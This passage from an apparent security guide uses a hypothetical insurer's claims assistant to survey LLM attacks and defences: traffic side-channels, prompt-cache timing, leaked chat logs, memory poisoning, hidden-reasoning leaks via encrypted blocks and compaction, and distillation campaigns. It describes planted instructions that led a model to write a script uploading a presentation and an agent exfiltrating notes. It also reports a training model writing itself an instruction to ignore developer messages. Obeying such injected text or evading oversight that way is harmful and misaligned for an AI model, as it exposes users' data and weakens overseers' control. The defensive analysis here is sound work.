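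This attack is now mostly of historical interest. Weiss and colleagues told the vendors about it in February 2024, and most changed their systems within a month. Four companies, Perplexity, WriteSonic, CKSource and Anthropic, did not answer repeated messages over six weeks.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried the easier task of recognising conversations about one chosen topic. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model generate 100 questions about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to 28 models from 11 providers, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages, holding back some phrasings for testing.

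They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% if it ranks every money-laundering conversation above all the others and about 50% if it guesses. They write that classifiers scored above 98% on 17 models, but their results table shows 12 above 98% and five more between 97% and 98%. The lowest scores, from 71% to 84%, were mostly for Amazon's and Google's models. Message sizes alone were usually enough to pick out the conversations, including with OpenAI's models, so the 2024 fixes evidently hadn't covered everything.

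### One conversation in 10,000

A high score in a balanced test can still mean a poor detector in practice. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, and a detector catches a share r of those conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The proportion of its alarms that are correct, called its precision, is

precision = r / (r + 9,999 × f)

If the detector misses none and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises about ten false alarms for each true one, so its precision is about 9%. For half its alarms to be true, it could wrongly flag no more than 0.01%.

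McDonald and Bar Or project that for 17 of the 28 models, an observer could catch 5–20% of the target conversations with 100% precision at this ratio. They warn that they are extrapolating from a small test. Their figures suggest that it included about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. For several models, the projected precision drops straight from 100% to 10.5% when the detector has to catch half the target conversations, which is exactly the drop that one false alarm among 2,340 would produce. If so, "100%" means no false alarms in about 2,340 conversations. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of unrelated conversations would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of doing that well, so the results can't rule out the detector in the example above.

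But an observer may not need high precision. A government that already suspects someone could watch that person's traffic for months and combine many weak signals. McDonald and Bar Or found that accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

### Fixes and later attacks

All these measurements predate the providers' fixes. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds a field of random text of varying length to the streamed reply, so that a message's size no longer reveals the length of its token. Microsoft's own account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), says the fix lowers the risk on its Azure cloud enough that the company no longer considers it practical.

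Microsoft is judging its own product here, and the measured change was modest, with the classifier's score for GPT-4o mini on Azure dropping from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft's view is partly supported by the rarity of the conversations an attacker is looking for, since even a small rise in false alarms makes them much harder to find. Two other defences gave similar results on OpenAI's version of that model. One groups five tokens in each message, and the other mixes in fake messages, which doubles or triples the traffic. Grouping worked much better on most of the other models tested.

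In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation from medical and legal applications, despite the defences then in use. Applications with a narrow subject, such as the claims assistant, may be easier to attack because the observer has fewer possibilities to consider.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six kinds of request was made, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy. They used only 60 different prompts and ran the models on their own server, without a commercial provider's padding. The classifier also chose from a complete list of possible answers, which a real observer wouldn't have.

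Agents make many calls to models and other programs, which leave distinctive patterns in their traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an attack called AgentPrint that identified which agent had produced a piece of traffic. Its F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, was 0.866 out of a maximum of 1. An employer could use the same technique to find agents that staff are running without permission.

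The insurer can avoid most of this by sending each reply in one piece instead of streaming it. The observer then sees no token lengths or gaps between tokens, though customers have to wait a few seconds with nothing on the screen. The observer could still see the reply's total length and how long it took. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work that used total response time to infer which language a model was translating into. Padding every reply to the next multiple of, say, 2,000 characters would hide most differences in length.

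### When a fast answer reveals someone else's prompt

A language model computes intermediate values for each input token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two inputs begin with the same text, a server can save the values for the shared part, or prefix, and reuse them. This saves computing time, so the first token of the second reply arrives sooner.

If the server shares these saved values among customers, an attacker can guess how somebody's prompt began, send the guess and time the response. An unusually quick response suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

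Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 for caches shared between accounts. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters from another. They compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if it had less than a one-in-100-million probability of arising by chance. Each test cost at most $8.44.

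Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI did so for an embedding model, but it shared the cache of its chat model GPT-4o mini only within each customer's organisation. After they reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

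The audit showed that an attacker could check a guessed prompt, which is much easier than recovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time but couldn't in practice. One extra cached token made too little difference to the response time, and they couldn't just repeat the measurement because their own guess was now in the cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) cites three earlier attacks that reconstructed prompts with 100% success. Gu and colleagues note that the experiments for two of these took place mainly in simulated settings. One ran without network delays, required the researchers to clear the cache between measurements, and took more than 200 measurements per token.

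At the insurer, a customer's question comes after the system prompt and the retrieved passages, and may be only 30 tokens long. Gu and colleagues found that shorter matching text was harder to detect, so a stranger would struggle to detect one question about a pipe. A long form letter in which only the name and diagnosis change would be an easier target, because the attacker would have few possibilities to test.

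Giving each user a separate cache is the strongest protection short of turning caching off. An operator that buys its model from a provider has to check whom the provider counts as a user, because all the operator's customers may reach the provider through one account. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes including the logged-in user's identity, protected by a secret key, in the label under which the server stores each cached prefix. Another user who guesses the prefix then gets a different label and no match. The insurer could still share the cached system prompt, which is the same for everyone, and separate everything after it.

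### Conversations left in the open

Ordinary mistakes have exposed far more conversations than any of the attacks on traffic or caches. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could query without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

That summer, conversations that users had shared turned up in search engines. ChatGPT users could create a link to a conversation and tick a box that let search engines find it, but some apparently ticked it without realising what it meant. The magazine Fast Company found about 4,500 of these conversations through Google. Forbes later reported more than 370,000 from xAI's Grok, whose share button published conversations without offering that choice.

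The largest case involves the app Chat & Ask AI, which passes questions to other companies' models but stores the conversations itself. According to Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*, a researcher could reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The total is his own figure, and he examined a sample of about a million messages to confirm the scale. DCOD's *Fuite massive* (2026) explains that the settings of the app's database, on Google's Firebase platform, let an outsider register as an ordinary user and read everyone's records. The researcher found similar faults in more than half of the iPhone apps he checked.

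The exposure at 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many models, is smaller but better documented, because the people who found it published their own account. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports an open storage folder with over 144,000 chat logs, including logs from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. Some of the chat logs contained home addresses and birth dates. An insurer that ran its assistant through such a service could have had its customers' data exposed without any mistake on its own servers.

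| Service | Cause | Amount exposed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Database with no password | Over a million log lines | Closed soon after Wiz's warning |
| ChatGPT, summer 2025 | Shared links open to search engines | About 4,500 conversations found | OpenAI removed the option and asked search engines to drop the pages |
| Chat & Ask AI, early 2026 | Firebase permissions too broad | About 300 million messages, by the finder's account | Few details of the fix, and no reply to Fox News |
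| 302.ai, August 2026 | Public storage folder | 17.6 million files | Closed, but no reply to Cybernews |

None of these exposures required any knowledge of how language models work. The defences are also ordinary and include denying access by default, regularly scanning one's own storage from outside, and warning users clearly before publishing anything.

The number of records is a poor measure of the harm. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had copied the files from 302.ai, but only the company could check who had downloaded them, and only if it had kept access records. The folder stayed open for about a month after its discovery, according to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*.

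### False entries in an agent's memory

Stored conversations carry a second risk besides leaks, because the service may read them again. If an agent has a long-term memory, the service adds the agent's notes from earlier sessions to the input of later ones. The insurer could give its assistant such a memory so that customers don't have to explain the same water leak twice.

The danger is that text the assistant reads can change its memory. If a repair firm's report contains an instruction to remember that the customer's excess is zero, and the assistant obeys, the false note will still be there next month when the customer makes another claim. Unlike a planted passage in the retrieval store, the note doesn't have to match the customer's question, because the service may include a short memory whole in every conversation. The note also remains if someone later deletes the report.

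In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made its Mac app send later conversations to his server. OpenAI blocked the route used to send the data. Microsoft found real websites that instructed AI assistants to remember them as trustworthy sources, with the milder aim of influencing recommendations.

Keeping a separate memory for each customer limits how far a false note can spread. Provenance records like those for the tickets would let staff remove every note that came from a dishonest firm. Facts that determine a payment, such as the excess, should come from the policy database every time, so that a false note can't change the sum paid.

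### Tampered logs

An intruder who can edit the logs can remove the evidence of a break-in or invent evidence against someone else. The logs also feed later fine-tuning, so a changed entry can affect the model itself. DeepSeek's database was open to this kind of attack, since Wiz reported that the open connection gave full control over it, not just read access.

An attacker can sometimes forge log entries without write access to the log. If the insurer's software writes each question into a plain text file, a customer can type a line break followed by text that looks like a separate entry. Storing the question in a labelled field prevents that. If staff use a language model to summarise the logs, a question can contain instructions for that model, so the summary shouldn't be the only thing they read.

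A hash chain makes later changes detectable. Each entry gets a fingerprint computed from its own content and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If somebody alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who controls the whole log can recompute all the fingerprints, so the insurer has to regularly copy the latest one to a separate system. If it does this every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour's entries without leaving a mismatch. A hash chain doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole log, and it can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it.

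### Keeping logs or deleting them

Security staff want to keep logs for a long time because some attacks are slow. An attacker who copies a retrieval store by asking 2,000 questions, at 20 a day, takes 100 days. A log that keeps each entry for 30 days never holds more than 600 of those questions. If nobody notices the pattern until five months after the first question, the log holds none of them. Logs also help the insurer find out which customers to warn after a leak.

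Customers are safer when records are kept for a short time, because attackers can't steal conversations that have been deleted. European and British data protection law also allows a company to keep personal data only for as long as the data's purpose requires. Backups can delay full deletion beyond the period stated in a policy. With the settings in the first table, a backup made on the log's 30th day keeps the conversation for another year, so a conversation in a "30-day" log can remain stored for up to 395 days.

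Other legal duties can require a company to keep the same data, so it can't promise customers that it will always delete it. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, though a home-claims assistant probably doesn't count as high-risk. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted to search them for copies of their articles. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds but had to keep storing new conversations until that September, including ones that users had deleted.

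The insurer can reduce the conflict by keeping the facts about each message longer than its text. Account numbers, times and message lengths take up little space, reveal less than the text and are enough to show that one account has asked 2,000 questions. The insurer could keep these for a year and the text for 30 days, with exceptions for conversations under investigation. To recognise repeated questions after deleting the text, it could use a secret key to make a fingerprint of each question and keep the fingerprint. Fingerprints miss reworded questions. Embeddings would catch many of those, but a thief could use the embeddings to reconstruct something close to the text.

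Backups need a different solution, because searching them for one customer's words is slow and expensive. The insurer can encrypt each conversation with its own key and store the keys apart from the backups. Deleting a key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including copies the insurer has lost track of. The hash chain stays intact if it covers the encrypted text. Deleting the key doesn't help with the analytics company's copy if the insurer sent the text unencrypted.

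## Why are a model's outputs themselves a target?

The insurer can delete its own copies of a conversation, but the customer still has the reply. A competitor who collects enough replies can train a model on them. Other software may act on a reply, so an attacker who influences the reply may also influence that software. Each reply also takes computing time, which an attacker can waste or charge to somebody else.

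### How a student model learns from a teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and fine-tunes the student to produce similar ones. The insurer does this with its own assistant whenever it fine-tunes on logged replies. A rival could ask the assistant thousands of questions about burst pipes and storm damage and train its own model on the replies. That model would learn some of what the insurer's model learned from the tickets, even though the rival never saw them.

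Each question would teach the student more if the interface also returned probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 60%, "no" 30% and "perhaps" 10%. A single reply contains only one of these words. With the full list, the rival can train the student to minimise

loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for a word and qᵢ is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two lists are the same, so the student also learns that "no" was a plausible answer. Without the probabilities, the rival would have to estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. The standard error after n replies is √(p(1 − p)/n), so estimating the 60% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,400 replies.

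Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. If the assistant's answer is only that a claim is worth £640, many rules could have produced that figure. The trace might show a repair bill of £1,100, minus £210 for an item the policy excludes, then minus the £250 excess. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) explains that a student model trained on a teacher model's traces can imitate how the teacher breaks a problem down, as well as its conclusions.

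In one cited experiment, researchers collected GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 10,000 prompts, along with the short reasoning summaries that OpenAI shows its customers. A separate model then used these to write plausible full reasoning traces. A student model with 7 billion parameters solved 76.0% of a set of 500 maths problems after training on these traces, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. The difference of 38 problems is probably too large to be chance, but it comes from one small student model and one subject. Training on genuine traces might help more.

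The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and on the computing power available for training. It also warns that a student may copy the teacher's abilities without its safety measures. This is plausible because someone who collects only programming answers will collect few refusals. Like a stolen model, the student runs without the filters on the original provider's servers.

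### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns that collected Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to Chinese AI developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes attempts to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The table takes OpenAI's figures from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. All the figures come from the companies, and outsiders can't check them against company records.

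| Company reporting | Accused | Volume | Stated grounds for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the firm's product plans |
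| OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot AI, for part of the activity | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users | No hard evidence given, according to CyberScoop |

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, partly because other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Its post doesn't include the metadata, which would be the strongest evidence. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release, but ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly.

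OpenAI's account is more cautious. The company could not tell whether the operators were all a single actor, and it describes the requests as attempts that did not necessarily succeed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out the lack of hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. According to Just Security, OpenAI had separately told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees wrote programs to collect outputs from American models. This partly supports Anthropic's account, though the two companies share a commercial interest in the matter. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

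Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September, saying they lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days.

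Panfilov and colleagues provide a little independent evidence on whether Kimi K3 learned from Claude's outputs. When they started Kimi K3's reasoning with a short fragment of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning, the rest of Kimi K3's reasoning and its answer shifted towards Claude's style. Another model, Inkling, showed no comparable effect. This is what one would expect if Kimi K3 had learned from Claude's outputs, but those outputs could have come from public web pages. The test also measured style, so it can't show how much ability Kimi K3 gained.

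### Theft, breach of terms or ordinary practice?

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a Chinese campaign to extract American AI capabilities and treats it as a threat to national security. On this view, the student models' developers take something valuable that the teacher model's developer paid to create. The Chinese ministry calls distillation a widely used, neutral technique. Anthropic agrees that it is widely used and legitimate, since developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. It objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms of service and the use of Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer access.

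The facts Anthropic has published fit a breach of terms better than theft. The account holders received answers that Anthropic's service was built to send, and nobody copied the weights. Calling this theft means arguing that the developer still has a claim on the answers after sending them. Publishers make a similar argument against developers who trained on their books and articles, so a developer that trained on other people's text without permission is in a weak position to make it.

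For a security team, distillation is an attack regardless of its legal status. The insurer could forbid training on replies in its terms of use, which would give it grounds for complaint against a rival who signed up, but the terms probably wouldn't bind someone who got the replies from a third party.

### How hidden reasoning leaked

The large American developers hide their models' reasoning partly to prevent distillation. To avoid storing the reasoning themselves, they send it to the customer's program as an encrypted block, so customers hold an encrypted copy of the hidden text. The program returns the block with the next message, and the developer's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from it.

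In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that the blocks weren't tied to one conversation or user, and often weren't tied to one model either. They gave blocks from strong Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models to weaker models from the same companies, and got the weaker models to write out the reasoning. However, no other Claude model they tested accepted blocks from Anthropic's Fable 5.

The researchers had no original traces to check against, so they compared the length of each recovered trace with the length the provider had billed for. In a companion article, Panfilov and colleagues report that 82% to 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the billed length. Similar length doesn't prove that the words are the same, but it rules out a short summary. They estimate that decoding 10,000 traces with a cheap Claude model would cost about $720, or 7 cents each.

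The weakness also exposed users' secrets, because people publish session logs without knowing what the encrypted blocks contain. The researchers decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 public sessions, and 4.9% of the sessions leaked at least one sensitive item. Of the 704 items from genuine users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Secrets often leaked when a user asked the model to remove them from a project, because the model first listed them in its hidden reasoning.

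The attack had stopped working by August, but OpenAI's changes did not cover compaction. OpenAI describes compaction as a way to shorten a long conversation while keeping what later turns need. A model writes the shorter version, which the customer again receives in encrypted form. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Xint used this feature to recover hidden reasoning.

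After OpenAI's fix, only the model that had produced a block of reasoning could read it. Compaction used that same model, and the Xint researchers got it to carry the reasoning over into the compacted conversation, which older OpenAI models could read and repeat. This worked at every level of reasoning effort they tried.

Xint discovered the flaw in August. OpenAI confirmed it, paid $6,000 and deployed a fix on 23 October, three days before Xint published. OpenAI did not describe what it had changed. In its September post, it had already confirmed that outside researchers had found weaknesses in compaction. If Xint's flaw was one of them, it remained unfixed for at least three more weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* notes that Xint did not report training a model on the traces, so the case shows that reasoning leaked but not how much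 a student model would have gained from it.

### When other software trusts a reply

A reply can do direct harm if a program runs, displays or forwards it without checking it. Panfilov and colleagues hid an instruction in an encrypted block and then asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script to add a slide to a presentation. The script added the slide but also uploaded the whole presentation to the attacker's server. The visible conversation contained no trace of the instruction, but someone who read the script could have noticed the upload. In a second test, an agent whose commands ran without review resumed a shared session containing a planted block and uploaded its research notes after every change.

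Displaying a reply can be enough for an attack to work, because web pages can contain program code. If a site inserts a reply into a page unchanged, any code in it runs in the reader's browser. The insurer's customer page shows replies as plain text, but the tool staff use to read the logs might not. Code that runs there could use a claims handler's access to other customers' files.

Information can also leak when a program looks up a web address. TechRadar's *OpenAI patches flaw allowing silent data leakage from ChatGPT conversations* describes an attack that combined prompt injection with such lookups. To find a site, a computer sends the site's name through the internet's directory system to a server that the site's owner can control. If the name contains part of the conversation, the owner receives it even if no page loads. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026.

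A model's output can be unsafe for the same model to read later. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had, in rare cases during training, written unauthorised instructions into its own compacted conversations. The instructions came from the model rather than an outside attacker, and one was to ignore messages from the developer.

The insurer's software should treat the assistant's replies as untrusted input. Before displaying a reply, it can convert the characters that mark code into harmless text. If the assistant proposes a payment, the software can accept only a claim number and an amount and check both against the policy database. These measures stop a reply from triggering unexpected actions, but an amount can pass every check and still be wrong.

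### Wasted and stolen computing time

Longer outputs take more computing time, and the length of a question poorly predicts the length of the output. On the programming problems that Panfilov and colleagues used, some models' hidden reasoning reached the 12,000-token limit.

Suppose the insurer's servers can generate 3,000 tokens a second, and customers use 2,400 of them, in eight replies of 300 tokens each. An attacker who sends one question every 20 seconds and gets a 12,000-token reply each time uses the remaining 600 tokens a second. Customers will start to wait, even though the attacker sends only one request in 161. If the insurer limits each reply to 600 tokens, the attacker has to send a question every second to do the same damage, which is easier to notice. The limit would also cut off replies to some honest customers with complicated claims.

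An attacker can also exploit the way a service charges for computing time. *GhostCompact* (Becker, 2026) describes a billing fault in OpenAI's compaction feature. In one test, OpenAI charged for 300 input tokens instead of about 200,000. Xint could make the compaction step do work other than summarising, so it built a program that searches software for security flaws. The program found a previously unknown flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, at an average discount of 40-fold. Someone collecting outputs for distillation would benefit just as much from such a discount. OpenAI fixed the fault on 21 September 2026.

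A thief can get a model's outputs without paying, even when billing works correctly, by using another customer's access key, which programs send with each request to identify the account to charge. Panfilov and colleagues found 62 access keys for various services in the hidden reasoning from real users' sessions. A thief who finds one for a language-model service can use it for distillation or sell the access, while the key's owner is billed and the provider's logs list the requests under the owner's account.

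A spending limit caps the loss, but a thief who uses it up also shuts down the owner's service. The insurer runs its own model, so a thief with a key to its internal interface would use up its servers' capacity instead of running up a provider's bill. If each program has its own key and limit, a thief who steals a test program's key can't use it to stop the claims assistant.

### What the defences cost honest users

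Rate limits are easy to apply and work well against a single careless account. But the campaigns in Anthropic's February report averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, and the July activity at OpenAI averaged about four requests per user. A limit low enough to stop this activity would also stop many ordinary customers. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of similar prompts. It has also tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, which makes it harder for honest applicants in these groups to get access. One network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with unrelated customer requests, so blocking a reseller's accounts can also cut off its other customers.

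The US security agencies recommend changing the responses sent to users suspected of distillation. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer pays for worse answers and may never find out. The insurer could not accept this risk for questions about cover, because a deliberately degraded answer might lead someone to abandon a valid claim.

Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder, but student models still learn from answers, and the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini suggests that summaries help to rebuild useful traces. Hiding it also means that users can't see what a model has retained, and they can remove secrets from a log only by deleting the encrypted blocks. Providers can prevent replay by keeping the reasoning on their own servers, but this requires more storage and adds complexity. They can also tie each block to one conversation and model, but customers can't take the reasoning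 with them when they switch models.

A watermark can't prevent distillation, but it might help to prove it afterwards. In one design, the provider secretly favours half of the vocabulary at each step. If ordinary text uses the favoured half 50% of the time and watermarked text 55%, the excess in n tokens, measured in standard deviations, is

z = 0.05n / (√n / 2) = 0.1√n

This is about 0.5 for a 30-token reply, which is no evidence, and 10 for 10,000 tokens, which is overwhelming evidence. A student model trained on many such replies might pick up the same preference, but rewriting the replies first would weaken it. Honest users may get slightly less natural wording, and the method works poorly for code or sums of money, where often only one token is right.

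OpenAI now also checks streamed replies and holds back text that might reveal hidden reasoning. Such checks can delay replies and may block a customer who only wants to know how the model reached its answer. They disrupt the insurer's service less, because its assistant needs to send only short, plain replies, than that of a provider selling programming help, which has to let through long replies full of code.

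## How does an asset inventory become a threat model?

An asset inventory is a maintained record of a service's assets, with their owners, locations, copies and uses. It becomes a threat model once someone works out what each kind of attacker could do to each asset and compares this with what known attacks require. The comparison can't reveal attacks on assets missing from the inventory.

### What an entry should record

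The insurer's entry for the log of customers' conversations might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of claims support |
| Location | Log server in the insurer's own data centre |
| Copies | Backups, the analytics company, the fine-tuning set |
| Source | Customers' questions, retrieved passages, the assistant's replies |
| Sensitivity | Personal data, including addresses |
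| Who can read it | Engineers, security staff, reviewers |
| Who can change it | Log administrators |
| Who can add to it | The assistant's software, and through it every customer and broker |
| Retention | 30 days, plus one year in backups |
| Assets derived from it | Fine-tuning set, then the fine-tuned weights; usage reports |

The "add" field is easy to fill in wrongly, because the server's permissions would list only one account that can write new entries, the one used by the insurer's own software. That software records whatever customers type as well as the retrieved passages, so customers can add text to the log, and so can a broker whose document comes up in a search. Filling in the field correctly requires tracing the text back to the people who wrote it.

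If a reviewer finds a planted conversation, the engineers can use the list of derived assets to identify the releases trained on it. They can also use the list to trace a release's faulty behavior back to the data.

Each copy of an asset needs its own entry or sub-entry, because the people who can reach it differ from copy to copy. The analytics company's staff, for instance, don't appear in the insurer's access lists. For files such as weights, the entry should also give the version and its hash, so staff can tell whether a server is running the right version.

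### What the official documents require

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires organisations that follow it to "maintain a comprehensive inventory of their assets", including how those assets depend on each other. This applies to developers, system operators and data custodians (those who control the permissions and integrity of the data). The insurer is all three, since it fine-tuned the model, runs it and looks after the tickets.

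The code doesn't list the fields of an inventory entry, but its other provisions cover several of them. Organisations must have a way to manage versions of their assets. Operators must tell users where and how the service will store and use their data, for example for retraining. Developers who train on public data must record where they got it, preferably with the web address and time of collection, so that they can check whether a reported poisoning attack affected them. The code only recommends recording how long data is kept. It doesn't require a named owner or a list of copies for each asset, but it does require organisations to delete a retired model's data securely, which is hard to do without knowing where the copies are.

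Two provisions apply to the insurer's reuse of logs. Organisations must repeat their checks on data when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. They must also use threat modelling to address any new security risks whenever they add or change a setting. If a manager switched on log reuse with a single configuration option, the insurer would have to reassess the threats.

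The government meant the code to become the basis of a standard from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025. It adopted the current version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as European Standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard's inventory requirement has the same wording as the UK code's. The government promised to update the code to match the standard, but by May 2026 its web page still listed only the original version.

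A European Standard isn't a law, so the insurer can ignore it unless a law or contract refers to it. But a business customer could make conformity a condition of a contract. The standard requires organisations to maintain the inventory, so the insurer would then have to keep it up to date rather than fill in a spreadsheet once.

In the United States, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* is at an earlier stage. The preliminary draft of December 2025 applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. That framework already covers inventories of hardware, software, services and data. After a 45-day comment period, NIST planned to release an initial public draft in 2026, followed by a final version. The details of the preliminary draft may change, so it is a poor basis for a contract.

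A bill of materials has the narrower purpose of listing what a system is made of. ETSI's guide to the standard's provisions defines a software bill of materials as a detailed list of software components, with versions and licences. A machine-learning bill of materials lists the models, datasets, parameters and training configurations used to develop and run a system. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, can also describe models and datasets.

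If researchers discovered poison in a public dataset, the insurer could use a bill of materials to check whether its base model had trained on it, provided the model's developer had disclosed the dataset. But a bill of materials doesn't cover who can add tickets to the archive or how long the logs are kept, so it can fill in only part of the inventory. Even that part may have gaps. GCSCC (2026), a research centre at Oxford, found that organisations' growing dependence on outside models, libraries and cloud services makes it hard to trace where components came from and who is responsible for them.

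### What attackers could do to each asset

Many methods of threat modelling start from an attack. The team picks one from a catalogue such as MITRE's ATLAS and looks for weaknesses in its own product that would make each step of the attack possible. It has to go through the product again for the next attack. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues start from the assets instead. The defender first records what attackers could do to each asset, then compares this record, called the adversary footprint, with any number of attacks.

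The insurer draws up its footprint stage by stage, because an asset's exposure changes between stages. During fine-tuning, the training program has to read the tickets and write the weights. It doesn't have to write to the ticket archive, so the insurer can give it read-only access. An intruder who takes over the program then can't permanently change the archive, but could still alter tickets in memory before the model learns from them. Once the assistant is running, its software has to read the weights but not write them, and the tickets don't need to be on the server.

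The order in which programs run can also affect what an attacker can do. Suppose the insurer's software sends each reply to the customer first and copies it to the log afterwards. An attacker who controls the logging program can't change what the customer sees, but can still read the conversation and change what the next model learns from it.

The people who fill in the footprint don't have to be experts on AI attacks. A hardware engineer may know only that a fault in a chip lets someone briefly change weights in memory. That is enough for the record, and a colleague can work out how an attacker might use the fault.

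### Assumptions about bought-in components

The insurer can't inspect the company that trained its base model. If it assumed that an attacker had complete control of the weights before the download, it could never use anyone else's model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues instead ask defenders to write down what an attacker might have been able to do and to justify any limits they assume on the attacker's abilities. They suggest justifying these limits with records of where the asset came from, the producer's reputation, and facts about the asset itself, such as wide use and study by independent researchers.

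For its base model, the insurer might write that nobody altered the file after release, because the hash matches the one on the developer's site. It might add that outsiders could have contributed to the training data, because the developer used public web pages. The insurer has checked the first statement, but it can't remove the weakness described in the second. It records both in the footprint in the same terms as its own weaknesses.

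These assumptions can also apply to another product that uses the same model, because they concern how the developer made the model. The consequences may differ, because a model that only sorts internal post can do less harm than one that assesses claims. The assumptions go out of date, for instance if the developer loses control of its website, so somebody has to recheck them.

The alternative is to leave out the supplier's risks. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi leave poisoning of the bought-in model's training data to service agreements with its supplier, and also exclude fine-tuning. These exclusions keep their threat model manageable, though it still has 33 data flows. An agreement may allow a hospital to sue the supplier, but it doesn't stop a poisoned model from giving bad advice. An insurer that downloads a free model may have no such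 agreement.

The UK code and the ETSI standard are closer to the Intel approach here. Operators that choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and put other controls in place. They must also rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

### Matching attacks to the footprint

The defender also needs a catalogue of attacks. Each entry lists the assets the attacker has to affect and the minimum capability the attack requires over each. For a backdoor, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say the attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the model's inputs to insert the trigger.

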